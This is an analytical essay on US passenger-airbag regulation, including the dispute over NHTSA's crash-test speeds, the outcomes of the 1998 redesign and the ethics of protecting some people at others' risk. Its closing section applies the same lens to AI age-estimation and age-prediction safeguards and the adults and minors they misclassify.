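- A weight sensor can switch the passenger airbag off for a child. Ford reportedly planned to do this below 45 pounds in its 2001 Windstar minivan.
- A pattern sensor reads the impression on the seat cushion and may be able to distinguish a child seat from an adult.

Near each threshold, these systems have what engineers call a gray zone, a range of speeds in which an airbag may or may not fire, or may fire one stage or both. NHTSA therefore left a gap between 16 mph, the highest speed that counted for the gentle inflation tests, and 20 mph, the lowest speed for the unbelted crash test. Carmakers could let the system switch from one stage to two within that gap.

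NHTSA estimated that if every vehicle had an airbag of the type built before 1998, airbags would kill 187 people a year in low-speed crashes: 105 children, 18 infants, 46 drivers and 18 adult passengers. Two-stage inflators combined with weight sensors could prevent up to 179 of these deaths, at a cost of $21 to $128 per vehicle across the designs NHTSA considered.

The estimate assumed that the systems always worked. John Graham of Harvard had criticized this assumption in 1998, and Albaum reports that he also thought NHTSA should compare advanced airbags with the depowered ones that carmakers were already selling. The choice of baseline mattered because depowered airbags turned out to prevent most of the same deaths.

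### Did the 30 mph test make airbags dangerous?

The most heated argument was about the speed of the unbelted crash test. It was also about who was responsible for the children's deaths, since the airbags that killed them were in cars that had to pass this test at 30 mph.

Carmakers and the IIHS blamed the test. An airbag has to absorb a lot of energy to stop an unbelted 172-pound man at that speed, and General Motors argued that this required a deep bag, which was more likely to injure a small woman sitting close to it. A shallower bag would be safer for her but would not reliably stop the man. The IIHS said that airbags also killed people in severe crashes. It believed the airbag was the most likely source of the fatal injuries in about 15 percent of driver deaths in frontal crashes of cars with airbags. It said it knew of no survivable frontal crash in which the airbag had been too weak,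 although NHTSA disagreed about the cases in its files.

Public Citizen, the Center for Auto Safety and Parents for Safer Air Bags, a group of bereaved parents, blamed the carmakers. The parents pointed out that many well-designed airbags had met the 30 mph requirement for years with excellent safety records. Public Citizen listed ways to make an airbag safer and still pass the test, including two-stage inflators, better folding patterns, tethers, and passenger airbags that opened upward from the top of the dashboard. It said carmakers should recall the cars if the old test did require dangerous airbags. NHTSA rejected a recall because it had not concluded that the test required excessive power, and because a better standard for new cars does not make every older car defective.

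The best evidence on this dispute comes from NHTSA's tests of 13 vehicles from the 1998 and 1999 model years. Carmakers had redesigned the airbags and certified the vehicles with the easier sled test, but NHTSA crashed the vehicles into a wall at 30 mph with unbelted male dummies. Eleven passed. In an Acura, the force on the driver dummy's thigh exceeded the limit, and in a Dodge Neon, the passenger dummy's chest acceleration reached 61.4 g, just over the limit of 60 g.

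These airbags were already killing far fewer people. In their first 27 months on the road, 1998 models had 0.48 airbag deaths per million registered vehicles, compared with 1.43 for 1996 and 1997 models over the same length of time. Part of this drop came from parents moving children to the back seat. Even so, carmakers had made their airbags much less dangerous, and most of the vehicles NHTSA tested could still pass the old test, so the test had probably not forced carmakers to build the more dangerous airbags.

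Differences between models support the same conclusion. The power of airbags varied widely before 1998, and some redesigned airbags were more powerful than older ones in other cars. Some of this variation was unavoidable, because a vehicle with a stiff front stops more abruptly and its airbag has to catch the occupant sooner. But carmakers could also change features other than power. Few had recessed the driver's airbag into the steering wheel in the early 1990s, but almost half of the 1997 and 1998 vehicles for which they gave NHTSA data had a recessed airbag.

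Carmakers still had a reasonable complaint, because one successful crash test doesn't give a company enough confidence to certify a whole model. NHTSA was also at fault for keeping a test that ignored children. But carmakers had mostly not used the safer designs the standard allowed.

This did not settle what the future test should be, because the new rule added a small female dummy. In NHTSA's 30 mph tests, more than half of the vehicles exceeded the new limits for that dummy. In a Toyota Tacoma, the forces on its neck were nearly three times the limit. But a 1999 Saturn and a 1998 Ford Taurus passed with both the male and female dummies, though neither vehicle had been designed for the new rule.

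### Why NHTSA chose 25 mph

The energy of a moving car rises with the square of its speed, so a 30 mph crash involves 44 percent more energy than a 25 mph crash. The sled test was equivalent to a crash at about 22 mph, so the 25 mph test involves about 29 percent more energy than the sled test.

NHTSA had first proposed to return to 30 mph. In early 2000 it sent the White House budget office a draft rule that set the test at 25 mph at first and raised it to 30 mph from September 2007. The published rule left out the increase. Brian O'Neill, the president of the IIHS, told Albaum that he believed Mortimer Downey, the deputy secretary of transportation, had made the decision because NHTSA was divided. O'Neill had lobbied for 25 mph and was not present when the decision was made, so his account is only weak evidence of who made it. The draft does show that the agency had recently preferred a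 different rule.

In the published rule, NHTSA illustrated the problem with a two-stage airbag. To protect an unbelted small woman at 30 mph with her seat fully forward, the first stage would have to inflate very quickly. That stage would also fire in a mild crash in front of a child who had slid against the dashboard. A carmaker could instead use both stages for the woman, but this would direct the airbag's full force at the people who sat closest to it. A 25 mph test made it easier to use a gentle first stage.

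The agency thought engineers would eventually solve this problem, perhaps with more inflation levels or sensors that tracked people's movements, but it could not predict when. It worried that a 30 mph requirement would push companies to install technology before it was ready. Another wave of deaths might turn the public against airbags. NHTSA therefore decided to resolve the uncertainty "in favor of minimizing risk", and called the lower speed an interim choice while it collected several more years of data.

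The danger was that carmakers would weaken their airbags until they barely passed the crash test. NHTSA calculated that such airbags might save 229 or 394 fewer lives a year than airbags designed for 30 mph, depending on the method, though they might also cause 1,345 fewer serious injuries. It thought this outcome unlikely because carmakers had not cut power to the minimum the sled test allowed, would save almost no money by doing so, and still wanted good results in the government's 35 mph crash ratings. In April 2000 they also promised in writing not to weaken airbags widely.

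Consumer groups replied that nobody could enforce a promise. They said General Motors had claimed in the 1980s that a car with a padded interior could pass a 25 mph unbelted test without any airbag. Public Citizen also pointed out that 55 percent of the people airbags saved each year were in crashes equivalent to hitting a barrier at 25 mph or more, and two-thirds of those people were unbelted.

These objections show why the test speed mattered, but not that carmakers would choose the weakest legal airbag. They had not done so when the sled test allowed it, so NHTSA's prediction rested on their recent behavior as well as promises. The rule also raised the top speed of the belted test to 35 mph, which meant engineers had to design for belted people as well as unbelted ones. When the two tests had the same top speed, engineers had designed mainly for the unbelted test because it was harder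 to pass.

### The 2004 appeal

Public Citizen and the Center for Auto Safety challenged the 25 mph test speed in the D.C. Circuit and lost. In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (Tatel 2004), the court first had to decide what Congress meant by "improve". The consumer groups compared the new test with the airbags then on sale, which already met the harder 30 mph test with the male dummy. NHTSA compared it with the legal minimum, the sled test.

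Judge David Tatel accepted NHTSA's comparison of the 25 mph test with the sled test. Congress had asked for better protection under Standard 208, which then included the sled test, and had even let the agency keep that test. At the time, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Compared with the sled test, the 25 mph test was an improvement, since NHTSA estimated that airbags that just met it would save at least 64 to 144 more lives than airbags that just met the sled test.

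This is a sound reading of the law, but it makes "improve" a weak requirement. A rule could permit worse airbags than the ones people were already buying and still count as an improvement, as long as the previous legal minimum was even lower.

The consumer groups also argued that NHTSA had used uncertainty as an excuse, which the Supreme Court had forbidden in the 1983 airbag case. Tatel disagreed because the agency had explained what it did not know and why this affected its choice. The agency could not predict the pace of new technology, had run few tests of light trucks with the small female dummy, and had seen many vehicles fail the new limits for that dummy at 30 mph. Tatel wrote that NHTSA "had no uncertainty about that uncertainty". He thought it was sensible to gather evidence before setting a long-term speed, though he acknowledged that the record might also have supported 30 mph.

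Joan Claybrook, the former head of NHTSA and by then president of Public Citizen, issued a statement the same day with Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety. In *Court Ruling in Air Bag Case Misguided; Public Remains at Risk* (2004), they said they were disappointed and repeated that the 30 mph test was 44 percent more stringent.

### What the 1998 redesign achieved

The strongest evidence about weaker airbags came two years later. *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane, 2006) used crash data through 2004 to compare vehicles certified with the sled test to the models just before them. In the newer vehicles for which NHTSA had full information, carmakers had depowered 84 percent of the driver airbags and 70 percent of the passenger airbags, and had redesigned some of the others in different ways.

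Kahane first showed how large the danger to children had been. In vehicles with first-generation passenger airbags, 351 children up to age 12 died in the front seat in frontal crashes between 1990 and 2003. The airbag killed 146 of them, or 42 percent, in crashes they should have survived. The share was 64 percent for infants, 6 percent for children aged 11 and 12, and less than 0.3 percent for drivers.

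The next table shows how the rate changed. It counts children whom airbags killed in low- and moderate-speed crashes.

| Airbags | Years | Children killed | Deaths per billion vehicle-years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-generation | 1990–1997 | 65 | 887 |
| First-generation | 1998–2003 | 75 | About 350 |
| Redesigned | 1998–2003 | 15 | 62 |

The rate in vehicles with first-generation airbags fell by about 60 percent, although the airbags had not changed. Most of this decline was probably due to parents changing their behavior. According to NHTSA, the share of infants and toddlers who rode in the back of cars with passenger airbags rose from about 70 percent in 1995 to about 90 percent in 1999. A National Safety Council official quoted by NHTSA reported that the share of parents who thought children aged eight or under could safely ride in front of an airbag fell from 78 percent in 1996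 to 18 percent in 2002.

Over the same calendar years, the rate was 83 percent lower with redesigned airbags than with first-generation ones. Comparing the same years controls for the general trend toward seating children in the back, but not for every difference between families with newer and older cars, so the redesign's effect may be slightly smaller than this figure suggests. It is still much larger than the 44 percent reduction NHTSA had forecast for children aged 1 to 12. Front-seat passengers up to age 12 also had a 45 percent lower risk of dying in frontal crashes of all kinds.

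Kahane found that weaker airbags did not significantly change the risk of death for drivers or for passengers aged 13 and over, whether or not they wore belts. NHTSA had thought that the risk for unbelted adults might rise by as much as 16 percent. Kahane's finding does not rule out a small increase, but one near the top of NHTSA's range would probably have shown up. The weaker airbags also killed fewer people who were too close to them, with rates 70 percent lower for drivers and 42 percent lower for adult and teenage passengers.

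One reason for this good result is that carmakers weakened their airbags less than NHTSA had anticipated. Peak pressure fell by an average of 13 percent, and the rate at which pressure built up fell by 24 percent for drivers and 18 percent for passengers. The airbags therefore hit people sitting close to them less violently but still filled enough to cushion those farther back. NHTSA had been willing to accept some adult deaths to save children, but the data show no clear sign that this trade-off was necessary.

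### What was left for advanced airbags to fix

These results make it harder to say what advanced airbags achieved. If the redesign's effects are applied to NHTSA's forecast of 187 deaths a year, only about 45 remain, including roughly 21 infants and children, 14 drivers and 10 adult passengers. Advanced airbags could then have prevented at most about 45 deaths a year from low-speed airbag injuries, not the 179 that NHTSA calculated from the older baseline. Graham's 1998 objection had therefore identified the main weakness in NHTSA's estimate, although the agency expected additional benefits from the new high-speed tests.

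The number of people killed by airbags each year fell from a peak of 53 in 1997 to almost zero. NHTSA confirmed two deaths in 2007 and one in 2008, then stopped publishing routine counts, though its investigators continued to watch for new problems. Nearly 90 percent of the deaths since 1990 had occurred in vehicles built before 1998. Carmakers only began phasing in advanced airbags in late 2003, so earlier redesigns and changes in where children sat must account for most of the decline.

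A gentler airbag could protect some people less. Chen (2013) noted in *Influence of Advanced Airbags on Injury Risk during Frontal Crashes* that US drivers still suffered serious chest injuries, although more than 85 percent wore belts and airbags were widespread. One hypothesis was that some airbags did not fire, or flattened completely so that the driver hit the steering wheel. This would be the opposite of the failure that killed children, and it could affect belted drivers as well as the unbelted men for whom regulators had designed the 30 mph test.

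### Lives saved and lost

The benefits grew as airbags spread through the fleet. NHTSA estimated that they had saved 5,303 people by March 2000, 72 percent of them unbelted. According to Kahane, the estimate had reached 16,905 drivers and adult or teenage passengers by the end of 2004, while NHTSA had identified 264 deaths from airbags by the end of 2005. That is about 64 people saved for each person killed. Mueller gives an estimate of 70,059 lives saved through 2019.

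NHTSA's final tally of airbag deaths was more than 290. About 68 percent of the victims were passengers, and over 90 percent of those passengers were infants or children. More than 80 percent of all victims were unbelted or improperly restrained.

Airbags have since also killed people by rupturing and throwing out metal fragments. Researchers have linked at least 24 deaths to ruptured airbags from the supplier Takata, and the ruptures led to a recall. In several more deaths, an airbag from another supplier, ARC, drove a piece of its inflator into the driver. Sitting 10 inches back does not reliably protect people from these fragments, and testing a sound airbag with a dummy cannot show that another airbag will rupture.

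## Arguments over saving many people at the cost of a few

By the mid-2000s, airbags had saved about 64 people for each person they killed, according to NHTSA. People who accept a ratio like this can still disagree about whether the government should have required a device that endangered children, because they differ on how to weigh a death it causes against one it prevents.

### Total benefit, seat by seat

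The most direct way to defend the requirement is to add up the benefits and harms of airbags and see whether the total was worth the money. John Graham of Harvard and several colleagues did this in 1997 in the Journal of the American Medical Association. According to *Passenger air bags can kill children*, a summary from the Medical University of South Carolina, they used a computer model to follow ten million hypothetical new vehicles for 20 years. They compared vehicles with only lap and shoulder belts, vehicles with belts and a driver's airbag, and vehicles with belts and both driver and passenger airbags.

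Graham's team measured the benefit in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in full health as one and a year with a disabling injury as less. This let the team combine deaths and injuries in a single total. Compared with belts alone, the driver's airbag cost about $24,000 for each quality-adjusted year gained. Adding the passenger's airbag cost about $61,000 for each further year. The team considered both figures comparable to those for well-accepted measures in preventive medicine.

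The passenger's airbag was worse value than the driver's, mainly because the passenger seat is often empty and children sometimes sit in it. NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 1,639 drivers and 189 passengers by February 15, 1997. It knew of 21 drivers, 38 children and two adult passengers killed by airbags. By these figures, airbags saved about 78 drivers for each driver they killed, but fewer than five passengers for each passenger they killed.

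Graham's team recommended moving children to the back seat, which costs almost nothing, as an immediate way to improve the passenger airbag's value. NHTSA forecast in 1996 that passenger airbags in a fully equipped fleet would save 714 adults and teenagers a year and kill 128 children. Based on that forecast, if every child sat in the back, the net gain would rise from 586 lives a year to 714, and the cost per life saved would fall by roughly 18 percent. If an adult would otherwise live another 40 years and a child another 70, the cost per year of life saved would fall by roughly 31 percent. Health economists usually give distant years less weight, which would reduce that figure to a little under 25 percent.

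Governments rarely check such forecasts afterwards. Thompson, Segui-Gomez and Graham (2002) did so for airbags in *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates*. The government's 1984 model no longer gave valid results with values from 1997, so they entered the 1984 assumptions into the 1997 model instead. Those assumptions made airbags look like better value than they turned out to be, mainly because analysts had overestimated how well airbags worked and how many people would be killed or hurt without them, and underestimated how many would wear seat belts. Thompson and colleagues still thought airbags were a reasonable investment, and concluded that this kind of analysis isn't always biased against regulation.

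The three errors did not include the harm to children, which was too small a share of the total to change the result much. This is a good reason not to judge a safety device by the total alone.

### Causing a death and failing to prevent one

In the same issue of the journal, Elisa Braver and colleagues at the IIHS called it "unacceptable for children to lose their lives in low-severity crashes" that they would otherwise have survived. NHTSA took the same view when it allowed weaker airbags. In *Sudden Impact* (1997), written for the libertarian Competitive Enterprise Institute, the philosopher Loren Lomasky went further and argued that the requirement itself was wrong. He accepted that airbags saved about two dozen people for each one they killed, but objected that the rule made one identifiable group safer by endangering another. He thought this violated Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody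 may use a person merely as a means to someone else's ends. He compared the rule to making a vaccine by deliberately infecting some people with polio and harvesting their tissue.

The comparison fails because the vaccine maker needs the victims to be infected, while nobody is saved because an airbag kills a child. If every child had moved to the back seat, the adults would have been just as well protected. The law professor John Mikhail discusses this distinction in a reply to Sunstein (2005), in *Moral heuristics*. Most people find it acceptable for a bystander to divert a runaway trolley away from several people and toward one, but not to push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Mikhail argues that this is because the death in the first case is a foreseen side effect, while pushing the man is a means of saving the others. Ziano, Wang and colleagues similarly found that 46 students in Hong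 Kong and 314 Americans online judged actions that caused harm as a by-product less harshly than actions that caused it directly.

Airbag deaths are side effects, so Lomasky's charge that the rule used children as a means is wrong, but his complaint that the government knowingly endangered one group for the benefit of another still stands.

Some psychologists would call even that complaint a bias. *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* describes a standard experiment in which people imagine a disease that kills 10 of every 10,000 unvaccinated children. They say whether they would vaccinate their own child if the vaccine killed none, one, two, and so on up to 10 in 10,000. Many refuse a vaccine that is less dangerous than the disease. This is hard to defend, because the same child faces both risks and is safer with the vaccine. With airbags, most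 of the people who gained were adults and most of the passengers killed by airbags were children, so this argument doesn't show that objecting to them was a mistake.

A better argument for the distinction compares each death with what would have happened without the rule. A child killed by an airbag in a 10 mph crash would probably have survived in a car without one, so the parents can say that the rule left their child worse off. An unbelted man who dies because engineers weakened his airbag would have been no safer without one, so his family can say only that the government could have helped him more.

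But this argument depends on comparing the rule with a world without airbags. By 1997 millions of cars had the stronger airbags, so a buyer could reasonably compare the new, weaker airbag with last year's. NHTSA also knew when it allowed weaker airbags that some adults might die as a result. Because it controls the test for every new car, it is responsible for any resulting adult deaths, even if the children's deaths deserve extra weight because airbags caused them.

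### Consent

Lomasky anticipated that defenders of airbags would point to vaccines, which also kill a few people. He answered that nobody can tell in advance whom a vaccine will hurt. Each person is safer for taking it, so it is a good bet for everyone, including those it ends up hurting. But regulators knew beforehand that airbags would be a bad bet for babies and some small adults.

One reply is that childhood is temporary. NHTSA's 1996 forecast implies that someone who spent their whole life riding in cars with that year's airbags would be roughly 24 times as likely to be saved by one after the age of 12 as to be killed by one before then. Judged from birth, airbags improve nearly everyone's chances of survival. A rule that helps one race at the expense of another is importantly different, because people don't usually change race.

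The reply is weaker for short drivers, because their height won't change, and it fails for a child who dies at five. And a part of the bargain that a better design could have removed isn't excused just because people would accept the bargain as a whole.

Lomasky wanted airbags to be optional or, failing that, to have a switch that turned them off or made them less forceful. Either would have let more adults decide for themselves, which is a good answer to a short driver's complaint. But a passenger rarely chooses the car, and a child never does. If a parent bought the optional airbag and put a toddler in front of it, the toddler would be in the same danger as under the mandate and have no more say. For children, choice only transfers the decision from a regulator to a parent, who may know the child better but may also know less about airbags.

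### Children who depend on others

NHTSA gave priority to children partly because they depend on others for protection, while an unbelted adult could buckle up. Lomasky made the point harshly, writing that the rules protected "the lazy and imprudent at the expense of babies".

Many of the children were also unbelted, and most could have ridden in the back. Lomasky agreed that their parents shared responsibility for the deaths. But he thought it was bad faith for regulators to require airbags because people could not be trusted to buckle up, and then to blame the deaths on people who had not been careful. He was right, because a child with a careless parent is owed as much protection as any other child, even if the parent may deserve less sympathy.

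The argument from dependence does not cover the short and elderly drivers whom airbags killed, since they were adults who could make their own choices. It also does not establish how many adults a regulator may risk to save one child. In NHTSA's worst case, weaker airbags would have saved 47 children and failed to save 431 unprotected adults and teenagers, about nine for each child. Using the same rough figures of 40 years of life for each of them and 70 for each child, the older group would have lost about five times as many years as the children gained. At the optimistic end of the forecast, the ratio was close to one to one, which is much easier to defend. Crash data later showed no significant loss among adults, but NHTSA could not have known this when it decided.

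### Public acceptance as a reason

NHTSA also argued that the public might revolt against airbags. Unlike the arguments about consent and dependence, this one is based only on the total benefit of airbags, which depends on whether the public will accept them.

Whether the risk of a revolt justified weaker airbags therefore depends on how likely a revolt was. NHTSA estimated that weaker airbags would, at worst, cause a net loss of about 350 lives a year, and it expected airbags to save about 3,000 a year once every vehicle had them. If a revolt would have ended airbags altogether, weakening them was worth that loss if it lowered the chance of a revolt by at least about 12 percentage points. If carmakers would still have sold airbags to half of all buyers after a revolt, the required reduction doubles. NHTSA gave no probability of a revolt, so nobody could check its reasoning.

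The argument also makes children's safety depend on publicity. If the same number of children had died but investigators had never traced the deaths to airbags, there would have been no danger of a public revolt, and so no reason of this kind to protect children. The argument is a prediction about politics. Regulators need such predictions if they want a rule to last, and the court that upheld the 1977 mandate required them to consider how the public would react. But giving priority to children needs a separate moral justification, because the public can also revolt for bad reasons, as William Coleman feared it would when he refused to require airbags.

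Public anger does not reliably depend on consequences, either. Sunstein describes an experiment by Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov in which people set penalties for companies whose vaccines or birth control pills had harmed someone. Some learned that a higher penalty would make the company produce something safer, while others learned that it would probably make the company stop making the product, leaving only less safe ones on the market. Most people, including a group of judges, set the same penalty in both cases.

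### Experiments on betrayal

In an experiment published in 2003, Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two equally priced cars with different airbags. With the first car's airbag, a driver in a serious crash had a 2 percent chance of dying from the impact. With the second, the chance was 1 percent, plus a 0.01 percent chance that the airbag itself would kill the driver. More than two-thirds of participants chose the first car, accepting 99 more deaths per 10,000 serious crashes to avoid one death caused by the airbag.

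The participants had understood the numbers. When Koehler and Gershoff offered a plain choice between a 2 percent risk and a 1.01 percent risk, people chose the lower one. Experiments with vaccines and smoke alarms had similar results. The researchers used the term "betrayal aversion" for people's strong dislike of harm from things they trust to protect them.

Koehler and Gershoff ran five later studies to find conditions that weakened the effect (*Safety First?*, 2011). The Skeptical OB's blog post *Vaccination and betrayal aversion* (2011), which quotes the paper, describes a version in which the safer smoke alarm had wiring that occasionally started fires. Most people again chose the more dangerous option. People were more willing to choose the safer one when the betrayal was an omission rather than an action, when they saw positive images or pictures of the risks, and when they were deciding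 for someone else. Newsday reported that most people also chose the safer car when the researchers attributed the extra risk to something other than the airbag.

The result about deciding for others contradicts Sunstein's prediction that people would make much the same choice for friends and relatives as for themselves. It also suggests that regulators, who decide for strangers, may feel this aversion less than the people they are trying to protect.

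Researchers have found the effect elsewhere, though it varies a lot. The closest parallel involves vaccines. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022) reports a preregistered experiment from March 2021 in which 888 Americans considered hypothetical vaccines. More than a third of them were betrayal averse, and acceptance fell by 8 to 26 percent depending on the type of betrayal.

Other studies use games in which the betrayer is a person. A player can keep $10 or take a risk that pays either $15 or $8. *How to explain risky choices in trust games* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011) describes a 2004 study in which players would take the risk in a lottery if the chance of winning was at least 37 percent, but wanted 54 percent when another player decided the outcome. A 2007 study only partly replicated this. *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) found the same general pattern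 across six countries. But when *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) measured 56 students individually, 45 percent were betrayal averse and 32 percent preferred to depend on a person. These games are only indirect evidence about airbags, because an airbag has no intentions.

Something similar may happen with automated cars. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) reviews research in which people demanded much more safety from automated cars than from human drivers. One reason is that most people think they drive better than average, so a car safer than the average driver doesn't impress them.

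Koehler and Gershoff's participants may have been reasonable, though Sunstein thinks they were misapplying a good rule. In his view, it makes sense to punish betrayal by a babysitter or a security guard, but people should choose an airbag if and only if it lowers their overall risk. Koehler and Gershoff replied that a death caused by an airbag does additional damage, because it can destroy a family's trust in carmakers and safety agencies and make people feel more vulnerable in general. They conceded that avoiding betrayal whatever the consequences would be unreasonable.

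Their reply justifies accepting some extra risk, but probably not this much. The participants' choice would make sense only if the loss of trust from one airbag death were as bad as 99 other deaths.

The experiments are also a poor guide to what happened in the 1990s. Every driver in the experiment was safer with the second airbag, but a parent with a small child in the front seat had good reason to fear the airbags of 1996. Even after the children's deaths became news, most people told Gallup they would prefer a car with two airbags. People who reject an airbag in a hypothetical choice may still buy a car that has one, so the experiments give only modest support to NHTSA's fear of a revolt.

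### Deaths during a delay

The parents of children killed by airbags knew what had killed them, and some founded organizations and lobbied regulators. Nobody founded an organization for people who died in 1980 in cars that could have had airbags but didn't. Their families had no way to know whether an airbag would have made a difference, and usually no reason to wonder. Researchers can estimate how many people airbags would have saved only by comparing death rates, which doesn't show who those people were.

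This makes delay look safer than it is. Officials who approve a dangerous device may have to face the families of people it kills, but they will almost never face the families of people who died because a useful device was postponed. People who die because of a delay lose as much as people killed by a device, and most of them did not agree to wait. If officials count only the deaths that investigators can trace to a decision, they will nearly always choose to wait.

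Estimates of how many deaths a delay would cause deserve the same scrutiny as other forecasts. NHTSA calculated in 1974 that each model year built without airbags would mean 8,900 more deaths. By 1996 it estimated that airbags in a fully equipped fleet would save about 3,000 lives, which is a comparable measure. Greater belt use explains some of the difference, but the errors that Thompson and colleagues identified also made delay look deadlier than it was.

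A delay can also save lives if engineers use the time to make the device safer. Suppose NHTSA had held back passenger airbags for one model year to get the gentler design that carmakers adopted in 1998. By its 1996 forecast, 586 more people would have died, after subtracting the children whom the older airbags would have killed. The redesign cut children's deaths by about 83 percent, or 106 fewer deaths a year on the same forecast. The delay would therefore have saved more lives than it lost only if carmakers would otherwise have kept building the older design for more than five years. They built it in large numbers for about five years, so on these rough figures the delay would have saved almost as many lives as it lost.

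NHTSA could have required tests with child dummies during the years when the mandate was stalled for other reasons, which would have reduced the danger without delaying airbags any further.

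## AI safety measures that harm some of the people they cover

AI companies now estimate their users' ages, watch conversations for signs that a user may be suicidal, and refuse requests that might help someone build a weapon. All these safeguards make mistakes, and they make more for some groups than for others. But the evidence of harm is much weaker than it was for passenger airbags, which raised children's risk of death. Researchers have mostly measured errors, such as software misjudging a girl's age, and have seldom studied what happened to people afterwards. An error is not subgroup harm if it only gives someone less protection than other people get or delays them by a few minutes.

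### Estimating age from a face

Age assurance means checking or estimating a user's age from documents, their face or their behaviour. It is meant to keep minors away from harmful material without shutting adults out. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) lists seven states, including Texas and Utah, whose laws require age assurance for social media or adult websites. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law on pornography sites by six votes to three, reasoning that it burdened adults' speech only incidentally.

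Hanaoka and colleagues work for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that tests face analysis software. By August 2025 they had tested 33 algorithms on millions of photos from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices.

Since no algorithm can reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, a site that wants to exclude minors can set a higher cutoff. Under a "Challenge 25" policy, people whom the software judges to be 25 or over get in, and everyone else has to prove their age another way. The policy can fail by admitting a minor who looks 25 or by challenging an adult who looks younger. (NIST calls the admitted minor a false positive, although for most safety systems that term means an alarm about someone harmless.)

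A higher cutoff admits fewer minors but challenges more adults. The figures below are for two of the algorithms, made by Regula and Viante. The figures give more weight to older minors, who are more likely to try to get in, and equal weight to every adult age from 18 to 71.

| Cutoff age | Minors admitted, Regula | Adults challenged, Regula | Minors admitted, Viante | Adults challenged, Viante |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
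| 22 | 2.1% | 6.9% | 37.0% | 0.6% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 12.6% | 12.8% | 3.6% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.0% | 2.5% | 10.5% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 25.5% | 0.3% | 18.8% |

At a cutoff of 25, Viante's algorithm challenged the fewest adults of the 33 algorithms, but only because it overestimated so many people's ages. It needs a cutoff of 31 to admit as few minors as Regula's algorithm, and at that cutoff it challenges 50% more adults.

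Better software would leave most of this burden in place. Seven of the 54 ages from 18 to 71 are below 25, so an algorithm that never made a mistake would still challenge 7 in 54 adults, or 13 percent. Regula's figure is almost the same. Although this is a small share of all adults, a good algorithm challenges nearly everyone aged 18 to 24 and hardly anyone over 30.

### Girls, boys and region of birth

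Minors' pass rates also vary a great deal by sex and origin. This table gives the percentage of 17-year-olds whom three companies' algorithms judged to be 25 or over.

| Algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, East Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, East Europe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regula | 7% | 1.3% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Yoti, third version | 11% | 12% | 5% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
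| Neurotechnology, first version | 39% | 24% | 12% | 76% | 36% | 6% |
| Neurotechnology, second version | 8% | 26% | 14% | 12% | 37% | 6% |

Most algorithms passed more girls than boys. The second version of Neurotechnology's software improved on average, but not for every group. Across all the groups that NIST tested, the share of 17-year-olds who passed fell from 35 to 17 percent. Nearly all of that improvement was among Africans, and the software was no better than before with East Asians.

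If the software wrongly estimates that a girl is 25, she gets less protection than a boy it blocks, but she is no worse off than if the site had no age check.

These figures do not show the effect of skin tone. NIST used region of birth as a rough proxy for ethnicity and did not try to measure skin tone from the photos, which it considered technically unreliable. It also expected algorithms to respond to many other features, such as cheekbones and eyebrows, so a gap between East Africans and East Europeans could have several causes.

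The gaps are shrinking. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in February 2026 an algorithm from ROC had the lowest average error of any submission for West Africans, 2.9 years for women and 2.5 for men. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in May differences between groups were falling among the newest entries. But one of those entries, from Entrust, wrongly judged 12.8 percent of men to be under the cutoff, compared with 6.0 percent of women. If software tends to rate women as older than men of the same age, that would explain both why more girls get in and why more men have to prove their age.

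Accuracy in ordinary use may be lower. For people aged 18 to 24, Yoti's third version was wrong by an average of 3.3 years on photos from immigration offices and 4.3 years on webcam photos from border crossings, which had worse lighting and angles. A selfie taken at home is probably more like the webcam photos. But someone at home can usually try again, which NIST's tests did not allow.

### Adults in teen mode

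OpenAI's ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, first estimates a person's age from usage and account data rather than from their face. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that OpenAI looks at the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use the service, how they use it and how old the account is. OpenAI began rolling out the system to consumer accounts in January 2026, according to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). Since August, anyone the system estimates to be under 18 automatically gets a teen version, even if they gave an adult's date of birth, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

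An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager keeps their account but loses access to some content, including romantic or violent roleplay and graphic violence. To regain access, they have to verify their age through Persona, an outside company. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who resented being treated as teenagers and having to hand over more personal information to correct the mistake. These complaints show that the system misjudges some adults but not how often, and OpenAI gives no error rate for adults. NIST's results can't be used to estimate one, because they are about faces and not about what people type or when. Students, teachers and people with new accounts might be especially likely to be mistaken for teenagers, but this is a guess.

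Most of these adults are only inconvenienced, but the harm is greater for those without a government ID. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or, as in Italy, both. Adults who can only provide a selfie are likely to pass if they look 40, but many who have just turned 18 will not. Software that is right on average will judge about half of people to be under 18 on their eighteenth birthday. A 2024 University of Maryland survey found that just over 1 percent of adult US citizens, about 2.6 million people, had no government photo ID.

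Handing over an ID also carries a risk. Persona deletes IDs and selfies within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. But in October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers who broke into a contractor's system may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Many of those users had sent in their IDs to appeal a decision about their age, after a first check had got it wrong or could not settle it. The breach is the clearest case of an age check leaving people worse off than no check would have, although the exposure of an ID is not in itself identity theft.

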